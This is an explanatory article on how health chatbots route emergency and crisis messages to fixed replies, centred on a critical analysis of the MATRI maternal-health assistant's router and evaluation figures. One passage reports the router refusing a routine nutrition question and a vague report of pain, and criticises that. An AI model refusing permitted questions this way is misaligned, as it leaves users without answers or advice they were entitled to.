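# Routing Emergency and Crisis Messages to Fixed Replies in Health Chatbots

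## How a chatbot chooses between a fixed reply and a generated one

A health chatbot answers questions about symptoms, medicines, pregnancy or mental health in an app, on a website or over a messaging service such as WhatsApp. Older chatbots picked each answer from a set of prepared texts. Many newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text, to write a new answer each time.

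A generated answer can fit the question closely, but it can also be wrong in a way nobody foresaw. A clumsy reply does little harm to someone who asks which foods contain iron, but it may seriously harm someone who is bleeding heavily in late pregnancy or who writes that they want to die. For messages like these, some developers keep the older method. Experts write a reply in advance that tells the person to go to hospital at once or gives the number of a crisis line, and the chatbot sends it unchanged or with a small insertion such as a local number. Such a reply is a template, and the part of the chatbot that decides which messages get one is the router. Any decision to tell a user to seek urgent care or crisis help, or to alert staff, is an escalation.

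Fixed replies don't answer the user's question. A woman with ordinary back pain who receives the emergency reply learns nothing about back pain, and may lose a day's wages travelling to a hospital that sends her home. Whether routing helps therefore depends on how well the router picks its messages and how bad the generated answer would have been.

### The path of one message

Suppose a woman writes, "34 weeks, head hurting since morning, seeing spots." The steps below follow the pseudocode in *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) for a maternal-health assistant in India whose router sends high-risk messages to templates.

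The software first prepares the message by detecting its language, making an English copy if a later step needs one, and picking out context, in this case that she is 34 weeks pregnant. Context can change whether a message counts as an emergency. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fever, which is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child.

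The pre-generation check runs next, before the language model writes anything. If a pregnant user reports a severe headache with disturbed vision, which can be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure, a good check catches the message and the chatbot sends the emergency template without passing the message to the language model.

If the check finds nothing, the router sends the message to the model for an ordinary generated answer, which is called pass-through. Many health chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the chatbot searches a collection of vetted documents and instructs the model to answer from the passages it finds.

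After the model drafts a reply, a check can still replace the draft with a template. One simple method is to have the model write a routing label on the first line of every draft. The software acts on the label and removes it before sending the reply. Another method is to test the draft against written rules. Under the rules that clinicians wrote for *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a reply to a message that indicates a crisis fails if it doesn't contain a recognised crisis resource, such as the American emergency number 911 or the crisis line 988.

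The later check can use the draft answer and the guideline passages behind it, which the early check doesn't have. If the woman had written only "head heavy, eyes funny", the early check might well have let her message through. The draft and the passages might then mention blood pressure and warning signs, which the later check can detect. But this depends on the language model having drafted something sensible, and templates are meant to avoid relying on that.

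### Where an emergency message can go

The simplest option is to send only a fixed reply. *ECHO* (Külçe, Esen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of the same name for people with chronic illness, tested on Turkish health questions. When a message explicitly describes a crisis, the software shows the patient's emergency contacts and never calls the language model. An expert can check every word in advance, and the user sees no other text that could distract from the instruction. But if the alarm was false, the user gets nothing they asked for.

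A chatbot can reduce the harm of a false alarm by combining a fixed reply with a generated answer. It puts "see a doctor today" at the top and the answer underneath, so a user who didn't need the warning just reads a few extra lines and perhaps worries. In a real emergency, the extra text may distract from the instruction or contradict it. MATRI allows the combination for symptoms that need same-day care and forbids it for immediate emergencies, which seems sensible.

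Some companies instead send the message to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, which works through the context at more length before it answers. Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog that the switch is temporary and happens message by message. The model still generates the reply, so no expert has read it beforehand.

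A similar approach keeps the same model but changes its instructions. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) built a layer that inserts a clinical escalation protocol into the model's instructions once it has confirmed a risk of harm. Psychologists who didn't know that there were two versions rated the replies in simulated conversations. The estimated chance of a proper escalation rose from 63% to 89% with GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Most of the team works at Sword Health, a digital-care company, and no real patients took part, but the gain is large enough that a model given such a protocol can be considered as an alternative to a fixed reply.

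Finally, the message can go to a human. At Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in India after they leave hospital, nurses answer the messages and the software flags the ones that look urgent. Cerebral, an American mental-health provider, uses its detector to send likely crisis messages to a specialist team. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team's daily median time to triage these messages was 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of over nine hours before. Each false alarm takes up some of the staff's limited time.

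### How the router recognises an emergency

Keyword rules look for words or patterns. ECHO's crisis rule fires when the name of a medication and a self-harm word occur close together, and its rules run in under a millisecond. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it fired. But keyword rules miss phrases their writers didn't think of. Cerebral's list of 275 words and phrases missed crisis messages containing "tired of being alive" and "not exist". A rule for "bleeding" also fires on "no bleeding", so developers add a guard that cancels a match when "no" or "not" appears shortly before it. A crude guard would also cancel the match in "baby is not moving, heavy bleeding".

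Similarity matching is meant to compare messages by meaning rather than exact wording. An embedding model turns the message into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings have vectors that lie close together. The router compares this vector with the stored vectors of known emergency symptoms, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and escalates if the closest match exceeds a threshold. "Soaked three pads since lunch" can therefore match "heavy vaginal bleeding" without sharing a word with it. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms. But embeddings capture a text's topic better than whether the text affirms or denies something. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine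 embedding models scored the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored a tie. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns of the same problem with "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour".

A developer can also ask a language model for a label. The prompt in *Between Help and Harm* (2025) defines a set of crisis categories and tells the model to return exactly one, with a brief explanation. Slang and misspellings matter less with this method, and the mistakes are mostly overestimates of urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 5.5% of the emergencies too low, but 97.1% of all their mistakes were ratings that were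 too high. Asking them how sure they were didn't help, because they reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 missed emergencies. Results improve when the model has less to decide. In a test of telephone triage, *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.47 when a model was asked directly and 0.95 when it had to choose the right nursing guideline and work through its questions. Noora Health leaves even less to the model, which extracts only symptoms and context before fixed rules give the verdict.

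Routers often combine these methods, running a fast check first and a slower one second. In ECHO, a trained classifier examines the messages that the keyword rules did not flag. In the Sword Health layer, a reasoning model instead examines the messages that a light classifier has flagged and removes false alarms, such as a figure of speech or an account of something long past.

Routing can still fail if the router examines only one message at a time, because a question about medication doses can look ordinary without the earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) discusses this problem at length. Reading the earlier messages only partly solves it. The Sword Health layer read them and flagged 92% of the conversations that psychologists judged risky, but only 57% of the individual messages they judged risky, partly because it often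 flagged the danger a turn or more after they did.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 1,000 messages, of which 10 are emergencies. The router escalates 90% of the emergencies and, by mistake, 10% of the other messages.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Passed through | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

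The base rate, the share of all messages that are real emergencies, is 1%. Recall is the share of emergencies that the router escalates, here 9 out of 10. Studies of urgency levels call the one missed emergency under-triage and the 99 needless escalations, or false alarms, over-triage. Precision is the share of escalated messages that are real emergencies, here 9 out of 108, or about 8%. Precision is low even though the router catches most emergencies, because ordinary messages are so much more common.

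Real base rates can be even lower. Crises made up 0.55% of the 102,471 patient messages that Cerebral received in October 2022. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At that rate, fewer than one in 200 alerts from the router in the table would be correct.

Test sets overstate a crisis detector's precision in real use because developers include a larger share of emergencies to have enough to count. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports a detector with a precision of 0.98, measured on 178 messages of which 104 were crises. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision on the 1,000 messages above would be about 24%.

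The rate of false alarms also depends on the messages the detector receives, so a precision figure means little without a description of those messages. In Cerebral's test set, the detector wrongly flagged 88% of the non-crisis messages. In live use, it wrongly flagged 3% of the non-crisis messages that got past the keyword filter, and its precision rose from 0.35 to 0.66 even though crises were far rarer. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference to how they built the test set. Many of its non-crisis messages came from patients in the week before a crisis, and those are harder to tell from crisis messages than one like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone."

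### When the template is the better choice

Low precision doesn't settle the matter against templates. A false alarm may do little harm and a missed emergency a great deal. Let p be the probability that a given message is an emergency. The template does less expected harm than the generated answer when

p × (harm of generated answer − harm of template, in an emergency) > (1 − p) × (harm of template − harm of generated answer, when there is none).

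The left side is the loss the template prevents if the emergency is real, and the right side is the loss it causes if it isn't. Doctors have long used a threshold of this form to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in an emergency the generated answer does 50 units of harm on average, because it sometimes fails to send the person to hospital, and the template does 10. With no emergency, the template does 3 units and the generated answer does 1. Among the messages that the router in the table escalated, the probability of an emergency, p, is 9/108, or 0.083. Using the template for these messages avoids an average of 0.083 × 40 = 3.3 units of harm per message in emergencies and adds 0.917 × 2 = 1.8 units in other cases, so the template does less harm overall even though 92% of the alerts are false. Among the messages the router passed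 through, p is 1/892, so the template would avoid only 0.04 units and add about 2, and the generated answer does much less harm. The two replies do equal harm on average when p = 2/42, or 0.048.

If the generated answer improves so that it does 20 units of harm in an emergency instead of 50, the left side for the escalated messages falls to 0.8 and the generated answer becomes the better choice, even though the router is only as good as before. If the generated answer became as safe as the template in a real emergency, no value of p would justify a template that does more harm in ordinary cases.

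Sometimes a chatbot needs more information before choosing either reply. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors, between which they should run a test before deciding on treatment. A chatbot can ask a question instead. *CARE-Bench* (2026) argues that the best response to a vague report of symptoms may be a targeted question with a brief safety warning, and the triage prompt in *Script Gap* (2025) includes a label for insufficient information alongside those for emergency and non-emergency. But asking takes time, and a woman with a haemorrhage needs help immediately.

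In practice, most of the quantities in the rule are guesses. Estimating p requires someone to check the messages the router didn't flag as well as the ones it did, and few services can do this. Cerebral counted a missed crisis only if the message reached the specialists some other way, and assumed the other unflagged messages were harmless. A router's similarity score can't be used as p, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of an emergency.

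The harms are even harder to estimate. Cerebral asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one missed crisis. They settled on twenty, which gives the same threshold of 0.048 as the made-up harms above. But those false alarms took up specialists' time, while a template sent by mistake harms the user, through worry or a needless trip to a clinic. Jha and colleagues name both harms but measure neither. In a real emergency, the harm of a template depends on whether the reader then calls the number or goes to the hospital, which can't be measured by a test that grades only the text of replies.

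## MATRI in India: how its router works and how often it errs

MATRI answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in India over WhatsApp. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it with Nivi, the company behind the askNivi messaging service; the Population Council Institute, a public-health non-profit; and the Sitaram Bhartia Institute, a hospital and research centre in New Delhi. Jha, Jain and colleagues published the first results in March 2026 in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*. A later version of the paper adds a larger benchmark and a live trial.

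askNivi has a large programme in Assam, in north-eastern India, where 195 women die for every 100,000 live births, compared with 103 nationally. By December 2025 the programme had enrolled 201,813 women, according to Munjral, Rawat and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India*. Women join by tapping a social-media advertisement or scanning a code at a clinic, where a nurse may help them sign up. They then receive two or three messages a week, from the tenth week of pregnancy until 15 weeks after the birth.

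Before MATRI, askNivi could only follow a script. It invited women to type their own questions so that its developers could learn what women wanted to know, but it couldn't answer them. The MATRI team used 781 of these questions, in English, Hindi and Assamese, to develop and test the new assistant. Many are short, mix two languages or leave out how far along the pregnancy is.

The assistant doesn't diagnose or prescribe. It answers everyday questions, such as those about food, and tells women with worrying symptoms to seek care. A trip to a clinic is slow and expensive for many users, so false alarms matter, but the team preferred them to missed emergencies.

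### The check before generation

The pre-generation check gives every message one of three labels. EMERGENCY_NOW calls for immediate care or crisis help, SAME_DAY calls for a visit to a doctor that day, and PASS lets the message through to an ordinary answer.

The software first works out whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a woman who has recently given birth or a newborn. Xu, Jha and Gottron present this step as central to the design in *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot*. Under MATRI's policy, a severe headache with disturbed vision is an emergency in pregnancy but a same-day matter after the birth. A fever of 102°F (39°C) is a same-day matter for a pregnant woman and an emergency for a baby in its first weeks.

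If askNivi has the week of pregnancy on record, the software uses that. Otherwise it searches the message for phrases such as "weeks pregnant" or "since delivery", and if it finds none, it treats the user as pregnant by default. This default can be dangerous. For example, if a mother writes only "fever 102 since last night" about her two-week-old baby and the platform has no record of the birth, the software would apply the policy for pregnant women and treat the fever as less urgent than it is.

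Keyword rules come next. Six groups lead to EMERGENCY_NOW and cover suicidal thoughts, domestic violence, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and signs of dangerously high blood pressure. Four more lead to SAME_DAY and cover breast infections, reduced movement of the baby, urinary infections with fever, and infected wounds. Each rule is a search pattern that allows some variation. For instance, one bleeding pattern matches any message in which "soaked" comes somewhere before "pads".

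The software's negation guard checks the 50 characters before a match and discards the match if they contain "not", "no", "never", "without" or "denies".

If no rule fires, the software compares an English version of the message with 22 stored descriptions of emergency symptoms. A cosine similarity of at least 0.50 to the closest description gives EMERGENCY_NOW, and a score from 0.30 up to 0.50 gives SAME_DAY. Since all 22 descriptions are of emergencies, a SAME_DAY result at this step means only that the wording loosely resembles one of them, and the symptom may be just as serious. For example, a woman who describes a haemorrhage vaguely could score 0.40 and get SAME_DAY.

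The keyword rules read the message in its original language, and the patterns that Jha and colleagues print are all in English. Unless the software also contains Hindi and Assamese patterns, messages in those languages depend on the similarity comparison, which runs after a language model translates them. The team avoids translating questions when the assistant searches its medical documents, because translation can change how a symptom sounds and how severe it seems. Translation could have the same effect in the safety check. In March the team reported nearly equal recall for the three languages, between 86.7% and 88%, but those figures appear to include emergencies that the language model caught later.

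### What the user receives

When a message is labeled EMERGENCY_NOW, a second keyword search, run on the English version, chooses one of three templates as the entire reply. A message about suicide gets crisis line numbers, and a message about violence at home gets domestic-violence helplines. The medical template tells the user to seek emergency care immediately and adds that the chatbot can't give emergency advice.

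In the version tested in March, the experts had written the templates only in English. A woman who wrote in Assamese could therefore receive an urgent instruction in a language she didn't read, whereas a generated answer would normally have been in Assamese. Jha and colleagues concluded that the service needs templates in each language.

Messages labelled SAME_DAY or PASS go to GPT-4-Turbo (OpenAI, 2023), together with passages from Indian and World Health Organization guidelines. For SAME_DAY messages, the user gets a template with the generated answer underneath. The first line of the model's draft must contain one of five routing labels: NOW-MH for a mental-health crisis, NOW-DV for domestic violence, NOW-MED for a medical emergency, SAME-DAY or PASS. If the model writes any of the three NOW labels, the software discards the draft and sends the template instead.

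The model can raise the urgency the first check assigned but can't lower it. If the similarity comparison gives SAME_DAY and the model writes PASS, the user still sees the same-day template above the answer.

The model writes the label first, so it chooses it after seeing the guideline passages but before writing any of the answer. Under the prompt, the model should choose NOW-MED if signs such as heavy bleeding or changes in vision appear in the message "or retrieved evidence". Applied literally, this rule would escalate many harmless questions, because pregnancy guidelines list many danger signs, and the team chose its document-ranking software partly because it ranked passages containing them higher. GPT-4-Turbo evidently doesn't apply the rule literally, because it let nearly all of the 781 real questions through.

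### Four messages traced through the rules

The woman in the previous section wrote, "34 weeks, head hurting since morning, seeing spots." "Seeing spots" is one of the published patterns for dangerously high blood pressure, and none of the guard's five words comes before it. The software assigns EMERGENCY_NOW, finds no mention of suicide or violence, and sends the medical template.

The software handles "Baby is not moving, heavy bleeding" less well. The guard discards the match for "heavy bleeding" because of the "not", and the software then tries the same-day rules, where "baby is not moving" fits the pattern for reduced movement. It assigns SAME_DAY without making the similarity comparison that might have detected the bleeding. Unless GPT-4-Turbo raises the urgency, a woman with two danger signs gets advice to see a doctor that day, followed by a generated answer. The model's prompt supports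 raising it, because it lists both heavy bleeding and a baby that has stopped moving as emergencies.

The guard could also cancel a match on suicidal language. In "I have no one and I want to die", the words "want to die" match a pattern, but the guard would suppress the match because "no" appears about a dozen characters earlier. The similarity comparison might still catch the message. Jha and colleagues give "I can't go on anymore" as an example of an emergency, but it fits none of the patterns they print, so some part of the router must cover indirect phrases. If the comparison also misses a message, detection depends on whether GPT-4-Turbo writes NOW-MH.

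The router can also mistake a message for a suicidal one. A woman who writes "I'm scared of the birth, I don't want to die" isn't suicidal. But "don't" isn't among the guard's five words, so the suicide pattern fires and she receives crisis line numbers instead of an answer about the birth.

These outcomes are inferred from the published rules, not observed, and the software in use may contain patterns or exceptions that change them. Still, the problem with the suicidal message would be easy to fix. The developers could switch the guard off for self-harm phrases and accept a few more false alarms, or cancel a match only if the negation directly applies to it.

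### Results on the benchmark

The team's partners wrote 150 patient profiles, each combining symptoms with a stage of pregnancy or the postpartum period, and decided how urgent each one was. The researchers turned the profiles into realistic questions, some alarmed and some calm. For the later version of the paper, they ran each profile in English, Hindi and Assamese, for a total of 450 evaluations. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

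| | Escalated | Passed through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate emergency | 131 | 4 | 135 |
| Same-day care needed | 108 | 27 | 135 |
| No emergency | 24 | 156 | 180 |
| Total | 263 | 187 | 450 |

The router identified 239 of the 270 emergencies, a recall of 88.5%, counting cases that needed same-day care as emergencies. Its precision was 90.9%, and it raised a false alarm on 13.3% of the non-emergency messages. Recall was 97% for immediate emergencies but 80% for same-day cases. This is better than the reverse, because a missed same-day case usually leaves more time for someone to notice.

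In March, Jha and colleagues had reported a recall of 86.7% on 150 queries. The difference from 88.5% is too small to mean much, because with 90 emergencies the 95% confidence interval around the earlier figure is roughly 78% to 92%. Running the same profiles in three languages tests the translation and the language model more thoroughly but adds no new medical situations, so 450 evaluations provide much less evidence than 450 separate cases would.

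The recall figures also don't reflect many errors about urgency, because an escalation counts as correct if an emergency of either kind gets any template. Telling a woman who is haemorrhaging to see a doctor that day, for example, counts as a success. When the team required the exact label out of three, accuracy fell to 66.4%, or 299 of the 450 evaluations. The router chose correctly between escalating and passing through 395 times, but in 96 of these it escalated a real emergency at the wrong level, which is 40% of the emergencies it caught.

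The harm depends on which template is sent by mistake. A woman with a breast infection who gets the emergency template loses the generated answer and may travel at night for something that could wait until morning. If a woman with a seizure gets the same-day template, she may wait when she shouldn't. The 97% recall for immediate emergencies is therefore an upper limit on the share of those messages that received an instruction to get help at once.

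### How much the first check catches

Of the 263 escalations, 103 came before generation and 160 came from the label that GPT-4-Turbo wrote. Even if all 103 early escalations were correct, the pre-generation check would have caught only 38% of the 270 emergencies.

In the later count, the keyword rules and the similarity comparison recognised a minority of emergencies, and a general-purpose language model recognised most of the rest. This contradicts, at least for the current system, Jha and colleagues' statement in March that a simple, fast routing step recognised most of the cases that needed escalation.

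The templates are still useful, because the woman reads the experts' instructions whichever check triggers them. But the developers can't inspect the model's decisions as they can a keyword rule, and those decisions may change when they replace GPT-4-Turbo with a newer model. The newer model could well do better, given GPT-4-Turbo's age, but the developers would have to rerun the benchmark to know. If the model were unavailable, the service would have only the first check.

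The effect of the first check is harder to measure. When it assigns EMERGENCY_NOW, the message never goes to GPT-4-Turbo for an answer, so we can't tell from the count how many of those emergencies the model would have caught by itself. Running the benchmark with the first check switched off would answer that. If the model alone caught nearly all of them, the first check would mainly add speed and a backup.

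### From the benchmark to a realistic base rate

Emergencies make up 60% of the benchmark, a far higher share than any health chatbot is likely to receive. The table below applies the benchmark's recall and false alarm rate to 1,000 messages with different shares of emergencies.

| Emergencies per 1,000 messages | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (the benchmark) | 531 | 53 | 91% |
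| 150 | 133 | 113 | 54% |
| 20 | 18 | 131 | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 133 | 3% |

At a base rate of 2%, about seven in eight escalations would be false alarms, which is a precision of about 12%. With the made-up harm values in the previous section, a template was the better choice whenever the probability of an emergency was above 4.8%. A precision of 12% would meet that condition, but 3% wouldn't.

MATRI's base rate of emergencies is unknown, and the rate varies widely between services. At Noora Health, Jagga and colleagues report that the software flagged 18.7% of 152,421 messages as emergencies. Nurses rejected 17.8% of those flags, leaving about 15% of all messages as emergencies by their judgment, close to the second row of the table. Noora's users are families who have recently been in hospital, many with a high-risk pregnancy or a sick newborn, and they know that a nurse will read their messages.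 A service that mainly sends weekly tips to healthy women should receive fewer emergencies.

### What happened with real questions

The results for the 781 questions from askNivi users differ from both the benchmark and the recalculation. The router answered only 17 of them with a template. Thirteen were refusals, which the router sends when a question seems unrelated to maternal health, and four were emergency escalations. Three maternal-health experts reviewed all 17 and judged the four escalations correct.

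If the benchmark's false alarm rate of 13.3% had applied to the 781 real questions, they would have produced about 100 false alarms. The experts found none among the emergency escalations, so the true rate for messages of this kind is unlikely to be much above 0.4%.

This is probably because the harmless messages in the benchmark are much harder to classify than most harmless messages in real use. Every benchmark profile is built around symptoms, so even the cases that need no escalation describe something that might be wrong. A question about which foods contain iron, by contrast, mentions no symptom that could trigger the router. In the live trial, only about a third of the messages that MATRI users sent in their first two weeks mentioned a specific symptom, condition, test result or similar concern, which supports this explanation. Cerebral's crisis detector, described in the previous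 section, also raised far more false alarms on its test set than in daily use.

The 12% precision at a 2% base rate is probably too pessimistic. The calculation corrects for how common emergencies are, but it assumes that non-emergency messages are as confusing as those in the benchmark.

But recall may not carry over either. If 2% of the 781 questions were emergencies, there would be about 16, and a router with a recall of 88.5% should escalate about 14 of them. The router escalated only four questions, so either real emergencies were much rarer than 2% or it missed most of them.

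There is a good case for the first possibility. The women typed these questions into a service that couldn't answer them, and someone who is bleeding heavily has little reason to do that. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that people may ask different questions once the system replies. If around 0.5% of the questions were emergencies, the four escalations could account for all of them.

The second possibility can't be ruled out, because the experts checked routing only for messages that received a template. The March version describes the four correct escalations as "0 false negatives", but that check couldn't find emergencies among the 764 messages that didn't receive a template. Clinicians also rated 59 generated answers for safety, which provides a little evidence about those messages. They found no serious problem on a scale that counts a missed emergency as critical, but a sample that small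 is compatible with serious problems in up to 6% of answers.

The router wrongly refused two messages. In one, a user described pain in vague terms, and the router treated the message as off-topic, though the experts considered it a potential crisis. The other was a routine question about nutrition. Jha and colleagues report that their partners would rather refuse some valid questions than respond badly to high-risk symptoms. That makes sense for nutrition, but a refusal is itself a bad response to pain that might be serious, because the woman receives neither an answer nor advice to see anyone. Asking where the pain was and when it started would have been safer.

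A benchmark made from profiles is also least informative about vague messages. A profile contains the symptoms that determine its urgency, so the question written from it usually does too, whereas real users leave details out. *Script Gap* tested language models on 3,153 real messages to another Indian maternal-health organisation. Four leading models, none of them GPT-4-Turbo, recognised on average 65% to 68% of the emergencies, depending on the language and script. These figures aren't directly comparable with MATRI's 88.5% because the definitions of an emergency differ, but they suggest that emergencies are harder to recognise in real messages.

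Messages typed in Latin letters are part of the difficulty, and they made up 83% of the Hindi messages in that collection. Across the languages, the models labelled 19.4% of emergencies in Latin letters as having too little information, compared with 11.9% of those in the language's own script. MATRI's prompt has no such label, so GPT-4-Turbo must either escalate these messages or pass them through. Most of the gap disappeared when a model first translated the Latin-letter messages into English. MATRI translates messages into English for its similarity comparison, but GPT-4-Turbo works from the original.

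### What the live trial could settle

The partners began a pilot in January 2026, and since 27 February they have randomly assigned new users to MATRI or the original askNivi service. In the first two weeks, MATRI users sent an average of 1.14 substantive messages each, compared with 0.73 in the other group. People who get answers evidently ask more, so the router has more messages to classify, and these may differ from the 781 the team tested it on.

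Each week the team reviews a selection of conversations for missed emergencies and needless escalations, so that it can find and fix faults. Jha and colleagues don't calculate an error rate from these reviews, partly because clinicians haven't confirmed the labels. The trial therefore provides very little information about how often MATRI's router errs, although it provides a lot about how much people use the chatbot.

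The analysis covers 45,995 substantive messages from MATRI users. With the benchmark's error rates and a base rate of 2%, the router would have escalated about 6,800 of them. At the escalation rate seen in the 781 earlier questions, it would have escalated about 240. Even a simple count of escalations in the service's own records should show which estimate is closer.

Measuring recall takes more work, because clinicians would have to read messages that the router let through. If 1% of messages are emergencies, a random sample of 5,000 contains only about 50. The team could reduce the reading by sampling more heavily from messages that scored just under the 0.30 threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample would still need some messages with very low scores, since one like "I have no one and I want to die" may not resemble any of the 22 symptom descriptions.

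## MATRI in India: what routing did to correctness and spillage

A router can pick the right messages without improving the replies users read, so Jha and colleagues tested MATRI's by running the same 781 real questions through four versions of the assistant and scoring every reply. Two versions retrieved guideline passages and told the model to answer from them, and two had the model answer without retrieved passages. In each pair, one version had the safety triage (the router and its templates), and the other sent every question to the model.

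GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers in all four versions. Because a model may rate its own writing too highly, the team used a different one, Google's Gemini Pro, as the LLM judge, which scores replies against a written rubric. It scored each reply on 13 criteria as 1 (excellent), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (problematic). The two versions with retrieval also received a score for the retrieved passages.

One criterion is spillage, which the rubric describes as "avoidance of excessive unnecessary information". If a woman asks which foods contain iron and gets a list of foods followed by three paragraphs on high blood pressure, those paragraphs are spillage even if they are true. Extra text is a nuisance on a small phone, and it can hide the line the reader needs.

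### The scores

The table gives the mean scores for the criteria that matter most here.

| Criterion | Retrieval, no triage | Retrieval, triage | No retrieval, no triage | No retrieval, triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Spillage | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Emergency flagging | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| "Don't know" use | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.39 | 1.32 |
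| Completeness | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| Tone | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Language match | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.83 |
| Grounding in passages | 2.48 | 1.89 | – | – |

Of the two versions with retrieval, the one with triage was more correct (1.39 against 1.57) and had less spillage (1.03 against 1.18). It was also better at flagging emergency symptoms and at saying when it lacked reliable information. If every imperfect reply scored 2 for spillage, about 141 of the 781 replies without triage contained too much information, compared with about 23 with triage.

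Some scores got worse (lower is better). Completeness went from 1.71 to 1.74, tone from 1.03 to 1.07, and language match, which measures whether the reply is in the language of the question, from 1.24 to 1.31. Without retrieval, language match worsened far more, from 1.24 to 1.83.

Jha and colleagues think that triage makes the model's answers more conservative, so that it strays less from the question and defers more often when it is unsure. They note that the model without retrieval or triage gave the most complete answers, probably because it was not limited to retrieved passages. They attribute the loss in language match to the templates, which existed only in English at the time. They conclude that triage improved safety without lowering quality.

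### How much the templates can explain

The router sent templates in reply to only 17 of the 781 questions. A template can improve a score by at most two points, if it replaces the worst possible answer with a perfect one. The most that 17 templates can move the mean is therefore

17 × 2 / 781 = 0.04.

Correctness improved by 0.18 and spillage by 0.15, so at least three quarters of the first gain and 70% of the second must have come from something other than the templates. The true shares are probably much higher, because few of the answers the templates replaced would have received the worst possible score. If those answers were typical of the version without triage and every template received a perfect score, the templates would have improved correctness by about 0.01 and spillage by less than 0.005.

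The bound assumes that the version Gemini Pro scored sent the same 17 templates that the experts later reviewed, which may be wrong. Jha and colleagues used the scores to refine the system before the expert review, and an earlier version may have routed more questions to templates. According to the rubric appendix, experts rated 100 replies, but the main analysis covers the 59 free-form answers. If the other 41 were templates, either the team deliberately picked many templates for review or the system was sending far more of them.

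But to explain the whole gain in correctness, the router would have had to send at least 70 templates, even if every answer they replaced had the worst possible score. If those answers had more typical scores, it would have had to send hundreds. That many templates should have hurt completeness badly, since a fixed reply doesn't answer the question, but completeness fell by only 0.03.

The English templates can't fully explain the language scores either. With retrieval, language match worsened by 0.07, and 17 English templates could account for at most 0.04 of that. Without retrieval, it worsened by 0.59, which would take at least 230 English templates, or nearly 30% of all replies. Again, completeness barely changed. More likely, GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of its own answers in the wrong language, despite an instruction to match the user's. If so, translating the templates is still worth doing,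 but it will fix only a small part of the problem.

### What else differed between the versions

Most of the improvement must therefore be in the generated answers. This is odd, because the pre-generation check does not change the messages it lets through. Given the same instructions and passages, the same model should write much the same answer as it would without triage.

It isn't clear whether the versions with and without triage had the same instructions. The appendices show that the versions with and without retrieval shared their guardrails, such as the ban on recommending specific drug brands and the fixed sentence for off-topic questions, and differed only in the passages and the instruction to rely on them. But Jha and colleagues don't state whether the versions without triage kept the instruction to begin each draft with a routing label.

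If those versions dropped the label, the comparison changed the prompt as well as the routing policy. Having to choose between "emergency" and "pass" before answering could well make a model's answer more careful. If they kept the label, the supposedly untriaged versions still contained part of the triage, because the same prompt includes an instruction to give only the emergency text when the model detects a danger sign.

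The passages may have differed too. The grounding score measures whether the retrieved documents contained the information needed to answer the question. Routing shouldn't affect that for a message that passes through, yet the score improved from 2.48 to 1.89, the largest change among the two retrieval versions. Jha and colleagues suggest that triage made the model less likely to ignore the evidence, but that would change the answer, not the documents being scored. In a separate test, the team changed only the software that ranks the passages, and the grounding score moved between 1.94 and 2.48, so a difference in the passages is enough to produce a change of about this size.

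One possible source of the gain is information about the woman's stage of pregnancy. Xu and colleagues describe the two retrieval versions as a "standard" one and a "stage-aware" one that also had triage. In MATRI's pseudocode, the software passes the stage to both the search and the step that writes the answer. If the standard version lacked this information, part of the gain came from knowing, for example, that a user was 34 weeks pregnant or had a newborn. That result would be useful but would have little to do with fixed replies.

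The scores without retrieval fit this explanation. The pre-generation check doesn't use the passages, so it should pick the same messages with or without retrieval, and its templates should help both versions about equally. But without retrieval, triage improved correctness by only 0.06 and spillage by 0.04, about a third as much as with retrieval. The larger gain with retrieval seems to have come through the passages or the way the model used them.

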